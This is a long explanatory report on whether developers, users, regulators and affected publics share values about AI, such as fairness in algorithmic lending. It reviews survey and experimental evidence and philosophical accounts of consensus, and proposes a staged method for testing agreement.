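# Do the groups with a stake in AI share values, and how can that be tested?

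## The claim that AI's stakeholders share values

The stakeholders in artificial intelligence (AI) include the companies that build it, the employees and customers who use it, the governments that regulate it, and the people it affects, such as those whose loans, insurance prices or job interviews it helps to decide. Companies, governments and researchers often claim that these groups share values, meaning that they want the same things from AI, such as safety, fairness and transparency. Reviews of ethics guidelines made the claim popular around 2019. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that the guidelines converged on five principles but differed on what those principles mean. *From What to How* (2019) described an emerging consensus but called it fragile.

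The claim can be true in one sense and false in another. Suppose researchers ask two groups how important fairness is when a bank uses an algorithm to choose borrowers, and nearly everyone in both groups answers "very important". The researchers then ask whether the bank should give up some accuracy to make the algorithm fairer, and the groups disagree.

Such a split is easy to produce. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, offered people a choice between two kinds of algorithm. An equal treatment algorithm leaves sex, race and similar attributes out of its inputs and applies one rule to everybody. An equal impact algorithm adjusts its decisions so that errors fall evenly across groups, which usually makes it less accurate. In their worked example, a bank with twenty applicants and a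 single approval threshold lends to 83% of the creditworthy applicants in the regular group but only 60% of those in a protected group. It misjudges six people, so its accuracy is 70%. If the bank lowers the threshold for everyone, 80% of the creditworthy protected applicants get loans, but the errors rise to nine and accuracy drops to 55%. Lowering the threshold for the protected group alone adds only one error, but the bank then treats people differently because of their group, and may have to defend that in court.

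In the main experiment, 1,975 US adults each made twelve choices of this kind, in lending, insurance and healthcare. Democrats chose the equal impact algorithm with a probability of .66 and Republicans with a probability of .33. In a follow-up with 594 people, on lending only, the probabilities were .66 and .34. Political parties are not groups with different roles towards AI, and Mourali and colleagues did not first ask anyone to rate the importance of fairness, so the experiment shows that the two groups chose differently but not that they agreed fairness was important. Still, both camps could call their choice fair, since a person can think it fair that one rule applies to all, or that equally creditworthy people have an equal chance of a loan.

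### The four groups

Testing the claim requires specifying whose values are supposed to match. The four groups that matter are *developers*, who build AI systems; *users*, who operate them or rely on their output; *regulators*, who make and enforce the rules; and *affected publics*, the people AI affects, whether or not they use it. In the bank's case, these are the firm that wrote the scoring model, the loan officer who consults it, the authority that supervises lending, and the applicants.

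Developers matter because they have to turn a value such as "fairness" into a threshold. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that guidelines too often describe values in unspecific language, which leaves developers to interpret them. The system then applies the developers' interpretation of fairness, even if other groups mean something different by it. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) lists five sets of people whose values count (direct users, affected individuals, the wider population, vulnerable groups and policymakers), but has no separate entry for developers. That omission is strange if the aim is to find out whose values a system carries.

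Users matter because they may want a system to respect both their own values and society's, which can differ. Regulators decide which values to promote and can require everyone else to comply.

The people AI affects are the hardest test of this claim, since they often have no say. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes them from the people involved in creating, deploying or profiting from AI, a group in which it includes developers, regulators and end users. It predicts that the most consequential failures will occur where the two groups are different people. This is consistent with the guidance documents reviewed in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), in which 26 organisations encourage stakeholder involvement as a way to shift some decision power towards affected communities.

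The groups overlap, which complicates any comparison. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, recruited 777 US residents as members of a society that automated decisions may affect, and 12% of them worked in machine learning. The study also offers weak evidence that affected people differ among themselves. Participants from minority groups found automated risk assessment in prison sentencing less acceptable than other participants did. But this was one of about two dozen comparisons and only just reached significance (p = 0.045), so it could easily be due to chance.

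### Values, principles, preferences and expectations

Much of the confusion about shared values comes from treating four different things as one.

A *value* is something a person considers important in general and uses to judge particular cases. For example, a loan applicant holds fairness as a value if she thinks lenders should treat people fairly and judges the bank's algorithm by that standard. McKinlay and colleagues similarly describe values as guiding factors in decisions, but add that cultures share them. A test of whether values are shared has to leave out that addition, which would make them shared by definition.

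A *principle* is a value that an institution has written down as a norm for AI, such as the principle on human-centred values and fairness in the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. A *preference* is a choice of one option over another in a given situation, such as picking an equal impact algorithm with 80% accuracy over an equal treatment algorithm with 90%. A preference is evidence of a value but not the value itself. An *expectation* is a belief about what AI will do, for example that automated lending will shut more people out of home ownership. People with the same values can have different expectations.

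Mistaking principles for values makes agreement look wider than it is. A bank and a civil rights group can both cite the OECD's principle even if the bank means equal treatment and the civil rights group means equal impact. The same mistake can also hide agreement. If two institutions hold the same value but one calls it "justice" and the other "fairness", someone tallying the words would count two values.

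People who choose the same option may hold different values. In the mortgage scenario of Bosri and colleagues, 75% of participants chose options that favoured accuracy over fairness, and 43% accepted strong bias. This doesn't establish a consensus that accuracy matters more, because many participants' explanations showed that they understood fairness more broadly than the formal definitions do and regarded an unfair outcome as a failure of accuracy. Somebody who picks the "correct" option may therefore be choosing fairness as she understands it. The wording also matters, because the options described bias as favouring brunettes, who have no history of exclusion from mortgages, and participants could remove the bias entirely only by accepting a "highly incorrect" result.

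Preferences also depend on the size of the trade-off. In the follow-up by Mourali and colleagues, the probability of choosing the equal impact algorithm was .83 when it reduced accuracy by 2% and .15 when it reduced accuracy by 15%. A researcher who showed developers the 2% version and applicants the 15% version would report a deep conflict of values between groups that might have answered identically if shown the same version.

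Differences in expectations mostly make groups seem to disagree about values when they don't. Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on a survey of 5,410 US adults and a separate survey of AI experts. The two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions, but both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation will fall short. If one took their predictions as evidence of their values, they would look like opponents, even though they want much the same thing on control.

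### How alignment research handles values

Most research on value alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, assumes that people share values but does not test this. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers from the field and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, though 90% treated values as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, typically by having people or other AI models pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

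Smart and colleagues chose four "seed" papers with more than 1,000 citations each. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite the seed papers, sorted these by number of citations, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the co-authors read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

This procedure has limits, some of which Smart and colleagues acknowledge. Ninety-four papers is a small sample for such a large field, it includes nothing published after 2024, and sorting by citations favours older work. The choice of seed papers probably matters more. Three of the four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that cite them were likely to work with preferences. The 82% figure is therefore much better evidence about this influential line of research than about everyone who writes on AI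 and values.

The 79% is also less reliable than it looks. The two readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a kappa of 0.22. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.) Kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here, but disagreement on one paper in four still means the criterion was unclear. If the 79% is an average over both readers' answers, then they agreed that about two thirds of the papers had no definition, which would still be a majority.

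McKinlay and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion using a different method. They searched a general database for papers up to November 2023, reviewed 172, and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. The screening was supposed to include only papers that attempted a definition, so the wider field may well be worse. However, only one person coded the papers, and a paper can define alignment without defining value.

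### What rests on the answer

A regulator that imposes one rule on all lenders can justify it by a vote or by the harm it prevents, whether or not people share values. It needs shared values only if it claims that everyone, including the loan applicants who lose by the rule, already wants what the rule requires. A company that gives one model to millions of people also needs them if it claims that the model's behaviour reflects what those people value. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes the hope behind such claims as a "global overlapping consensus" on principles that people with very different systems of thought could each endorse. It adds that this consensus has real value only if it comes out of deep and inclusive discussion. *Relative Principals* argues that the hope cannot be met, because any value that applies to all of humanity has to be so abstract that it no longer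 tells a system what to do.

The argument is convincing about "fairness" in the loan case, but it does not show that every shared value is equally empty. Researchers can test whether people agree on anything definite enough to guide a decision.

OpenAI has tried to test this for its own models. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. This is evidence that a company's principles overlap with the preferences of many users, but OpenAI acknowledges its weaknesses. OpenAI staff selected the prompts, participants had to read English, nobody had to weigh one principle against another, and the ranking model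 had itself learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI also concedes that no single default will satisfy everyone. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which plays a similar role for that company's models, calls for care and practical wisdom rather than any fixed set of "correct" values. The difficulty remains, because people who disagree about the loan algorithm will presumably also disagree about what it would be wise for the bank to do.

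Institutions already act on such claims. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to open up its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned. They also report that nobody had evaluated the method independently. Their source is an earlier article by one of them.

People testing the claim can make two opposite errors. One is to announce a consensus that does not exist, so that people on the losing side of a disagreement are told they have already consented. Mittelstadt (2019) warned against this in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, when at least 84 initiatives had published high-level statements on AI ethics. Their principles resembled those of medical ethics, but AI development lacks the common aims, professional norms and accountability that make principles work in medicine. He thought the apparent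 consensus hid deep political and normative disagreement.

The opposite error is to miss a consensus that exists. If a regulator mistakes the gap between experts' and the public's predictions for a clash of values, it may give up on a rule about personal control that both groups would support. Large samples can also lead to this error, because they make small differences detectable. With 23,700 choices, Mourali and colleagues could detect that people chose the equal impact algorithm two percentage points more often in insurance than in healthcare. That difference is statistically significant but too small to call a division over values.

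Guarding against both errors requires several steps in order. The tester first decides what would count as shared values, since people can endorse the same value but differ on its priority, meaning or application. The next step is to choose the groups and the people who will represent them. To study institutions, the tester compares published principles with laws and actual conduct. To study people, the tester asks them to rate values, choose between options and give up some of one value for another, then checks that the words and scales mean the same to each group. Only then is it worth calculating whether the groups agree. The tester also has to check whether the wording, format or analysis produced the result, most carefully when the process was designed to find consensus.

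## Deciding what would count as shared values

The statement "developers and the public share the value of fairness" is almost impossible to refute, because if the two groups disagree about a lending algorithm, a defender can reply that both still care about fairness. A testable version has to specify what the groups agree on, how closely they agree, and what result would show that they don't.

### Levels of agreement

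The least demanding claim is that the groups *endorse* the same value. In the lending case, developers, loan officers, supervisors and applicants would each say that fairness matters when a bank decides who gets a loan. The claim fails if a sizeable share of any group says fairness doesn't matter. That is unlikely, because respondents can call fairness important without giving anything up.

Groups that endorse the same value may still rank it differently. A tester can ask people to rank fairness, accuracy, privacy and speed, which stops them from rating everything "very important". The claim that the groups share values fails if most applicants rank fairness first and most developers rank it third.

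A ranking doesn't show how much of one value people would trade off for another. Two groups could both rank fairness above accuracy, but one might accept a loss of two percentage points in accuracy for a fairer algorithm and the other a loss of ten. Trade-off questions reveal this difference if they present every group with the same losses. The claim that the groups share values fails if one group rejects the fairer algorithm at a much smaller loss than another.

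The groups may also *mean* different things by the value. A claim of shared meaning fails if, say, developers call the equal treatment algorithm fair and the equal impact algorithm unfair, while applicants say the reverse. This affects how to read the other levels, because two groups that both rank "fairness" first don't agree on what matters most if they mean different things by it.

People who mean the same thing by a word such as "fair" may apply it differently because they disagree about the facts. A loan officer and an applicant may both think that a fair algorithm gives equally creditworthy people an equal chance, but only the officer believes that the bank's algorithm does this. The tester should therefore give every group the same facts before asking for a verdict on a case. If the verdicts still differ, the claim that the groups share values fails.

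Lastly, the groups may favour the same thing for different *reasons*. A supervisor may favour the equal impact algorithm because she thinks the law requires it, an applicant because he thinks it is decent, and a bank because it fears lawsuits. These differences would refute a claim that the three share reasons, but most claims about shared values in AI don't cover reasons.

People can reach the same verdict on a case while disagreeing about which value decides it, so agreement at a demanding level does not guarantee agreement at an easier one. A tester therefore needs separate evidence for each level the claim covers.

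### Similarity between groups and agreement within them

Suppose that half of the developers prefer equal treatment and half prefer equal impact, and that the applicants split in the same way. The groups then have the same mix of views, but neither has a consensus. Now suppose that all the developers prefer equal treatment and all the applicants prefer equal impact. Each group is unanimous, and they disagree completely. If both groups have 100 members, a researcher who pools the answers will count 100 votes for each algorithm in either situation, and can't tell from those totals which situation is the real one.

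Convergence requires both similarity and agreement. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of two groups that give the same answer. The tester fixes a threshold t and a margin m in advance, and requires that

p₁ ≥ t, p₂ ≥ t and |p₁ − p₂| < m.

With a threshold of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, groups at 85% and 90% converge. Groups at 60% and 62% do not, because both fall below the threshold. Groups at 82% and 98% do not either, because they differ by 16 points. A very high threshold makes the margin redundant, because two groups that both reach 95% cannot be more than 5 points apart. With four groups, the margin has to hold between the highest share and the lowest.

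Whether 82% and 98% should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. A regulator who only wants to know whether a rule has broad support in every group can drop the margin, but a company that claims its users and engineers feel equally strongly about privacy has to keep it. The tester has to choose the support threshold and the margin before seeing the data, and justify them by how the result will be used. The tester also has to allow for sampling error, which is covered in the section on calculating agreement.

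### Agreement without shared reasons

Several philosophers have argued that people can agree on something substantial while disagreeing about why. They differ on what the agreement is about.

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how a democracy can remain stable when its citizens hold opposing religions and philosophies. He answered that they can all affirm one political conception of justice, each from within their own view. In his model case, a religious believer supports it because her faith leads to a principle of toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill supports it because of a general moral theory about how to live. A third person supports it because he thinks its political values are sufficient on their own and normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

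Rawls's overlapping consensus requires more agreement than people who borrow the phrase tend to assume. He wanted a conception that ranks political values, and he thought agreement on it "worthless" unless people also agree on how to weigh evidence when applying it. So people must endorse the same values, rank them the same way, mean the same things by them and largely agree on how to apply them, and only their deeper reasons can differ. A survey in which everybody endorses fairness would fall far short of showing the "global overlapping consensus" hoped for in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*.

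Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only because breaking it would be against its interests. His example is sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who would have tolerated each other only until one side became strong enough to stop doing so. The test is whether support for the shared principle survives a shift in power. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, but the test applies fairly well to AI. If a bank supports a fairness rule while the supervisor can fine it and abandons the rule once the supervisor loses that power, the two never had an overlapping consensus.

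The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, observes that people who disagree on the largest questions can still agree on abstract formulations such as "freedom of speech", which lets them write a constitution, or on particular doctrines and practices, which lets them live under it. In this report's terms, the first is agreement on endorsement and the second is agreement on application. In lending, people could agree on the principle that algorithms must be fair without agreeing on a rule that banks must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, or agree on the rule without agreeing on the principle.

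In *Equity and Principles*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1982) reported a real case of agreement on application. In the mid-1970s he worked with a US national commission on the ethics of experiments on human subjects. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Many onlookers expected endless quarrels, but the commissioners came close to agreement on almost every recommendation, even on details such as how to obtain consent for research on five-year-olds. They never split into scientists against non-scientists. When they asked themselves which principles justified their recommendations, however, the Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones.

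This is one participant's recollection, and the commission's own work complicates it. Beauchamp points out that the commission eventually produced three basic principles, each tied to a practical guideline: respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to the assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to the selection of subjects. The commission set out these principles in its Belmont Report, and the National Academies describe them as the basis for its recommendations. The accounts are compatible if Toulmin's "principles" were the religious and philosophical grounds that the commissioners brought with them. The commissioners would then have agreed on cases and on some general principles but not on the reasons behind them, which is close to what Rawls described.

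According to Toulmin, the commissioners agreed as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. He contrasted this with the American abortion debate, which he thought had reached deadlock because each side appealed to an unqualified right. Deadlock may instead lead people to appeal to unqualified rights. Even so, if Toulmin is right about the commission, a study that only asks people about their principles could miss agreement that would be obvious if it asked about cases.

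### One word and rival meanings

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described the reverse situation, in which people endorse the same thing but can't agree on what it is. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays best, and they know the other supporters disagree. Every team wants to be champion, but no general rule can decide between the styles.

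Gallie thought that concepts such as democracy, art and social justice work in this way. People use them to praise an achievement that has several parts, which they can reasonably weigh differently, and nobody can predict which new developments will come to count as examples of it. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the word, and defends that use against theirs. He thought that only two descriptions of social justice were in common use. The first is that people receive what they merit. The second is that people cooperate to produce what a worthwhile life requires and distribute the product so that everybody who cooperates can have such a life.

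One objection is that these disputes are just confusions, in which each side uses the same word for a different concept. Gallie replied that a genuine contest has two further features. First, all sides trace their use of the word back to an original example whose authority they accept, as many democratic movements do with the French Revolution. Second, it is at least plausible that competition between the sides helps to develop what that example achieved.

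The bank and the civil rights group both demand "fairness", so a tester can give them separate names for equal treatment and equal impact and ask again. If both sides accept the two labels and find that they agree about what the bank should do, they were only confused by the word. If they accept the labels but still disagree about what it should do, they rank two distinct values differently. If each insists that the other's version isn't really fairness, the concept is probably contested in something like Gallie's sense. Because all three cases start with the same quarrel over a word, the quarrel is poor evidence of a conflict of values without this test.

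### Whether agreement on AI principles hides disagreement

Mittelstadt used Gallie's term in the 2019 paper where he warned against celebrating consensus on AI ethics. He argued that AI has so many uses and stakeholders that any search for common values ends in abstract words such as "fairness" and "dignity". People can sincerely interpret these words in ways that lead to different requirements, but the conflict appears only when somebody has to put them into practice. Consensus on a principle also does not justify the rules that developers derive from it, because each step from a principle to a norm, and from a norm to a technical requirement, involves a new decision that needs its own justification.

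Doctors also work with abstract principles, with some success. Mittelstadt attributes this to four things that AI development lacks:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe duties to the patient, whereas developers in private companies owe theirs mainly to shareholders.
- Medicine has centuries of professional norms, which it has revised after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study.
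- Ethics committees, professional boards and similar bodies turn medical principles into working rules.
- A negligent doctor can lose her licence, but a software engineer whose professional association expels him can usually carry on working.

These contrasts are good reason to doubt that principles alone will change how AI companies behave, but they are much weaker evidence that the stakeholders disagree about values. Mittelstadt concedes that there is much disagreement over what "health" means, so doctors' success with principles can't depend on everyone meaning the same thing by them, and seems to depend instead on institutions that settle disputes. A developer who neglects fairness to meet her manager's deadline is responding to her incentives, and may value fairness as much as any loan applicant does.

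Mittelstadt reviewed what the ethics initiatives had published, compared it with the literature on medicine, and predicted that conflicting requirements would "almost certainly emerge". He did not measure disagreement either. His prediction is plausible, and the split between Democrats and Republicans that Mourali and colleagues found fits it, though political parties aren't stakeholder groups. But the prediction needs a possible result that would refute it. For example, groups that endorse fairness might choose the same rule in most of a range of lending cases when given the same facts. Without such a test, the claim that groups disagree deep down is as hard to refute as the claim that they share values, because one can always say that the disagreement lies deeper.

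Part of the comparison is also out of date. In 2019 AI had no unified regulatory framework. The European Union has since passed its Artificial Intelligence Act, although it does not give developers a doctor's duty of loyalty to the people they serve. Other critics think Mittelstadt undervalues principles. Elizabeth Seger, as summarised in *High Theory and Ethical AI* (Silk, 2022), argues that principles give developers a common vocabulary and a starting point for building professional norms. That may well be true, but people can still disagree while using the same vocabulary.

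### Values that nearly everyone already holds

John P. Nelson is more hopeful in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). He thinks people looking for consensus on AI should begin with what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values. These are a society's near-consensus beliefs about citizens' rights and obligations and the principles on which government should rest. They come out of long political struggle and change slowly, whereas opinions about a new technology can change fast.

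Nelson cites a survey by Bozeman of more than 2,000 US citizens. Over 90% supported free speech, religious freedom, equality between the sexes, equal civil rights, and physical liberty and safety. Over 80% supported privacy, access to health care, economic opportunity and protection of minority interests.

By most standards these figures show agreement on endorsement among the US public, but they don't show that stakeholder groups agree, because they describe the public as a whole. If every member of a group making up 5% of respondents rejected a value, total support could still be 95%. Developers and regulators each make up a much smaller share than that. The figures also don't show how people would rank the values or trade one for another, and Nelson notes that the pursuit of liberty can come at the expense of equality. He also accepts that everyone supports fairness in the abstract while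 people "disagree vehemently about what is fair in practice".

So Nelson and Mittelstadt agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since both expect people to widely endorse the same values but disagree about how to apply them. Mittelstadt expects some of these disagreements to be intractable and thinks we should welcome them as a sign of serious ethical thought. But Nelson expects citizens who deliberate together to find areas of agreement, and he gives some examples of agreement on application. For example, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which prohibits distributing explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Few Americans also want AI to advise people about their faith in God or to help govern the country.

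The examples count against the strongest reading of Mittelstadt, that shared values never guide a decision about AI, but they are fairly easy cases. Hardly anyone will publicly defend fake explicit images of real people, whereas the lending case involves a conflict between two respectable ideas of fairness. This suggests that agreement on how to apply shared values varies from case to case, so a tester who wants to generalise needs hard cases as well as easy ones. Also, a law is direct evidence only that enough legislators voted for it.

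### What agreement would justify

Suppose a tester shows that all four groups converge on a rule for lending algorithms. The regulator could then truthfully say that the rule reflects what these groups want, and a bank that objected would find it harder to claim that the regulator was imposing alien values. If the groups converged only on endorsement, the regulator could say only that they all think fairness is important, which would not support any particular rule.

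Even the stronger result would not make the rule right. In Rawls's example, sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants bitterly opposed each other but shared the belief that a ruler has a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. We now think that belief was wrong, and because they disagreed about which religion was the true one, sharing it made their conflict worse. Convergence also does not show the views of people outside the sampled groups, such as those who never applied for a loan because they expected to be refused.

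In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles. He considers three ways of doing this. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights. The second is to ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. The third is to combine differing views through voting or similar methods. Evidence of shared values bears directly only on the first. If a test finds that the groups don't share values, the other two methods could still produce fair principles.

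### A template for the claim

The template below is filled in for the claim that developers of credit-scoring models, loan officers, banking supervisors and loan applicants share the value of fairness in automated lending. Every question goes to all four groups. A row fails if any group falls below the threshold or if any two groups differ by the margin or more. The numbers are illustrative, with a stricter standard for endorsement because it is so easy to endorse a value. The meaning row comes second because a failure there changes what the ranking and trade-off rows can show. The tester should publish the completed template before collecting data and afterwards claim agreement only for the rows that passed.

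| Level | Question for all four groups | Threshold and margin | Example of a result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Is it important that a lending algorithm is fair? | 90%, 5 points | 97% of applicants say yes, but only 84% of developers |
| Meaning | Which is fair, equal treatment or equal impact? | 80%, 10 points | Every group splits 50/50 |
| Ranking | Where does fairness come among fairness, accuracy, privacy and speed? | 80%, 10 points | 85% of applicants put it in the top two, but only 55% of loan officers |
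| Trade-off | Would you give up five points of accuracy for the algorithm you consider fair? | 80%, 10 points | 82% of applicants would, but only 40% of developers |
| Application | A bank's single approval threshold rejects more creditworthy people from a protected group. Should it keep the threshold, lower it for everyone, or lower it for that group? | 80%, 10 points | 85% of applicants would lower it for the group, and 85% of supervisors would keep it |
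| Reasons (only if the claim is that support is more than a truce) | Would you keep the rule you chose if your own group could write the rules alone? | 80%, 10 points | 90% of applicants would, but only 45% of developers |

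## Choosing and sampling the groups

After writing down the claim, the tester needs to find people in each group to ask about it. Survey researchers draw samples from a *sampling frame*, a list of everyone they could select. Anyone missing from the list can't be in the sample, no matter how many others answer. A bank has a list of its loan applicants, but nobody has a list of all AI developers or of everyone AI affects.

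Pew Research Center's surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts show how much depends on such lists. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the surveys, which ran between August and October 2024. Journalists still cite the results as proof that the two groups are far apart.

### Developers

"Developers" include researchers who devise methods, engineers who build products, and executives who decide what to release, and these groups can want different things. Ryan and colleagues (2022), in *An AI Ethics 'David and Goliath'*, used three workshops with AI developers and practitioners to examine conflicts between the business interests of AI organisations and the values of their employees. Workshops can't show how common such conflicts are, but the conflicts are reason enough to sample executives and engineers separately.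 A tester who interviews only executives may mistake what the company wants for what its engineers want.

Pew had no ready-made list of experts, so its researchers compiled one from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit. The researchers removed people who lived outside the US, which left 8,377 names. They found email addresses for 7,933 of them. Respondents also had to confirm that they lived in the US and that their work or research related to AI.

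This definition of an expert can include people who don't develop AI, such as a lawyer who gives a talk on AI policy, and it excludes some who do technical work, such as an engineer who maintains a bank's scoring model and never publishes. Of the experts who answered, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company, and 40% were students.

The mix of experts in the sample affects the results. Among all the experts, 55% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. Among experts at private companies, the figure was 39%, 20 points below the public. For a claim about the people who build commercial AI, the full expert sample therefore hides most of the difference from the public. Confidence is an expectation rather than a value, but the same could happen with a question about values.

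A company's staff list includes engineers who don't publish, but the tester needs the company to share it. Employees may also answer cautiously if they think their employer is involved. A list of people who contribute to public code repositories leaves out those who work on secret projects. The tester can sample from two lists and check whether the answers differ.

People on the list may also refuse. Only 12% of Pew's experts completed the survey, even though Pew offered a $25 gift card after its first invitations produced very few responses. Pew could not correct for the low response because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the whole expert population. It says that the results represent only the experts who responded. The margin of error of 3.1 percentage points covers chance, but not the possibility that people who answer surveys about AI and society think differently from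 those who ignore them.

### Users and affected publics

A company can sample its users from its account records, although these may leave out people who tried the product and gave up on it. Otherwise, researchers can sample the general population and ask who uses AI, but this misses people who use it without realising. In Pew's survey, 27% of adults thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 79% of the experts thought people in the US did. The experts were only giving their impression, but many people do use a navigation app without thinking of it as AI, so it's better to ask about particular products.

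Using AI at work is different from choosing it at home. A loan officer, for example, uses a scoring model because the bank bought it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, cites a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 58% of employees reported using AI at work regularly or semiregularly. The survey was online, and in Nigeria the respondents were unusually urban and educated. Such a sample probably overstates how many employees use AI, and it may misrepresent what they want from it.

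Researchers usually study the people AI affects by sampling the whole population. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It then weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on gender, race, education, party and several other characteristics. This is much better than inviting volunteers, but the response rate was 3% after accounting for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can correct for graduates being more willing to answer, but not for differences that Pew did not measure.

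A general sample can also miss the people with the most at stake. When Pew asked whether AI would do better than humans at deciding who gets parole, 10% of the public said it would, but the sample excluded people living in institutions, including prisoners. A study of parole has to include prisoners, and a study of lending should sample from the bank's applications, including the ones it rejected. Advice centres could help find some of the people who never applied, but this wouldn't show how many there are.

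If few of the rejected applicants belong to a particular minority, the tester can select more of them than their share of the population and then reduce their weight in the overall figures. Pew did this for Asian adults, Black men and Hispanic men, which made its estimates for these groups more precise. Pew could not report separately on Black or Hispanic experts in its expert survey, because only 2% of respondents were Black and 5% were Hispanic.

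Users and affected publics overlap. A third of the adults Pew surveyed had used a chatbot, so a comparison of "users" with "the public" would count them in both groups. The tester should record every role a respondent has and decide in advance how to classify people with more than one. For the lending claim, an applicant who uses a chatbot at home is still an affected person, because the chatbot has nothing to do with the loan.

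### Regulators

These surveys hardly cover regulators. Only 2% of Pew's experts, about 20 people, worked in government, even though its conferences included one on algorithms in government. Pew considered them too few to report separately, and some may have been scientists with no role in regulation. Stanford HAI's chapter on public opinion draws on surveys of the public, employees and AI experts. It reports that 31% of Americans and 81% of Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, but these figures do not measure regulators' own views. The surveys therefore do not test whether regulators share the other groups' values.

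Regulators are hard to survey because there are few of them, but this has one advantage. If a tester draws *n* people at random from a group of *N*, and a share *p* of them give some answer, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

The last factor is close to 1 when the group is large, but it shrinks as the sample approaches the whole group. Suppose a banking supervisor has 60 staff who work on lending algorithms, and 40 randomly chosen ones answer. If half of those 40 favour equal impact, the margin is about 9 points, compared with 15 for a sample of 40 from a large population. If all 60 answer, there is no sampling error, but the result still applies only to that supervisor, not to regulators in other countries or to the legislators who wrote the law.

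Officials may also give their institution's view instead of their own. A supervisor who personally prefers equal treatment may say "equal impact" because that is her authority's policy. The tester should ask about the authority's position and the official's own view separately, and record the answers separately. Promising anonymity helps only if the promise is credible, and in a team of five a job title is enough to identify someone. The tester may need to combine results from several authorities before publishing anything.

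### What the gaps between experts and the public measure

Pew put the same questions to experts and the public, with the following results:

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive impact on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US overall | 56% | 17% |
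| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Would like more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| More concerned that government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |

The first four rows are about the next 20 years. Pew asked half of each sample about jobs and the other half about medical care and the economy, but gaps of 40 to 50 points are much too large to be due to chance.

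These are gaps in expectations, so they can't show that experts and the public have different values. But whether someone calls an effect "positive" depends partly on their values. Two people might both predict that AI will do most of an accountant's routine work, but one might welcome this while the other thinks it makes the job pointless. Values may therefore contribute to the gap on jobs, but nobody can tell from these answers how much.

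The same goes for questions about concern. Among the public, 56% were very or extremely concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with only 25% of experts. Experts may care less about people losing their jobs, or they may think job losses are less likely. Only 39% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64% of the public. To separate the two explanations, the tester can specify the outcome in the question: "Suppose AI makes diagnoses more accurate but one in ten hospital staff lose their jobs. Would that be good or bad overall?"

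Newer surveys of experts don't solve this problem. Stanford HAI also cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts and the public to forecast things like the share of work hours that AI will assist, and an Elon University survey about how AI will affect human abilities by 2035. Both collect expectations. Stanford HAI's summary that experts and the public "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future" is fair if it refers only to what they expect, not to what they want. Agreement about the future wouldn't show shared values either. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on elections, but two people who make the same prediction can still want opposite things from elections.

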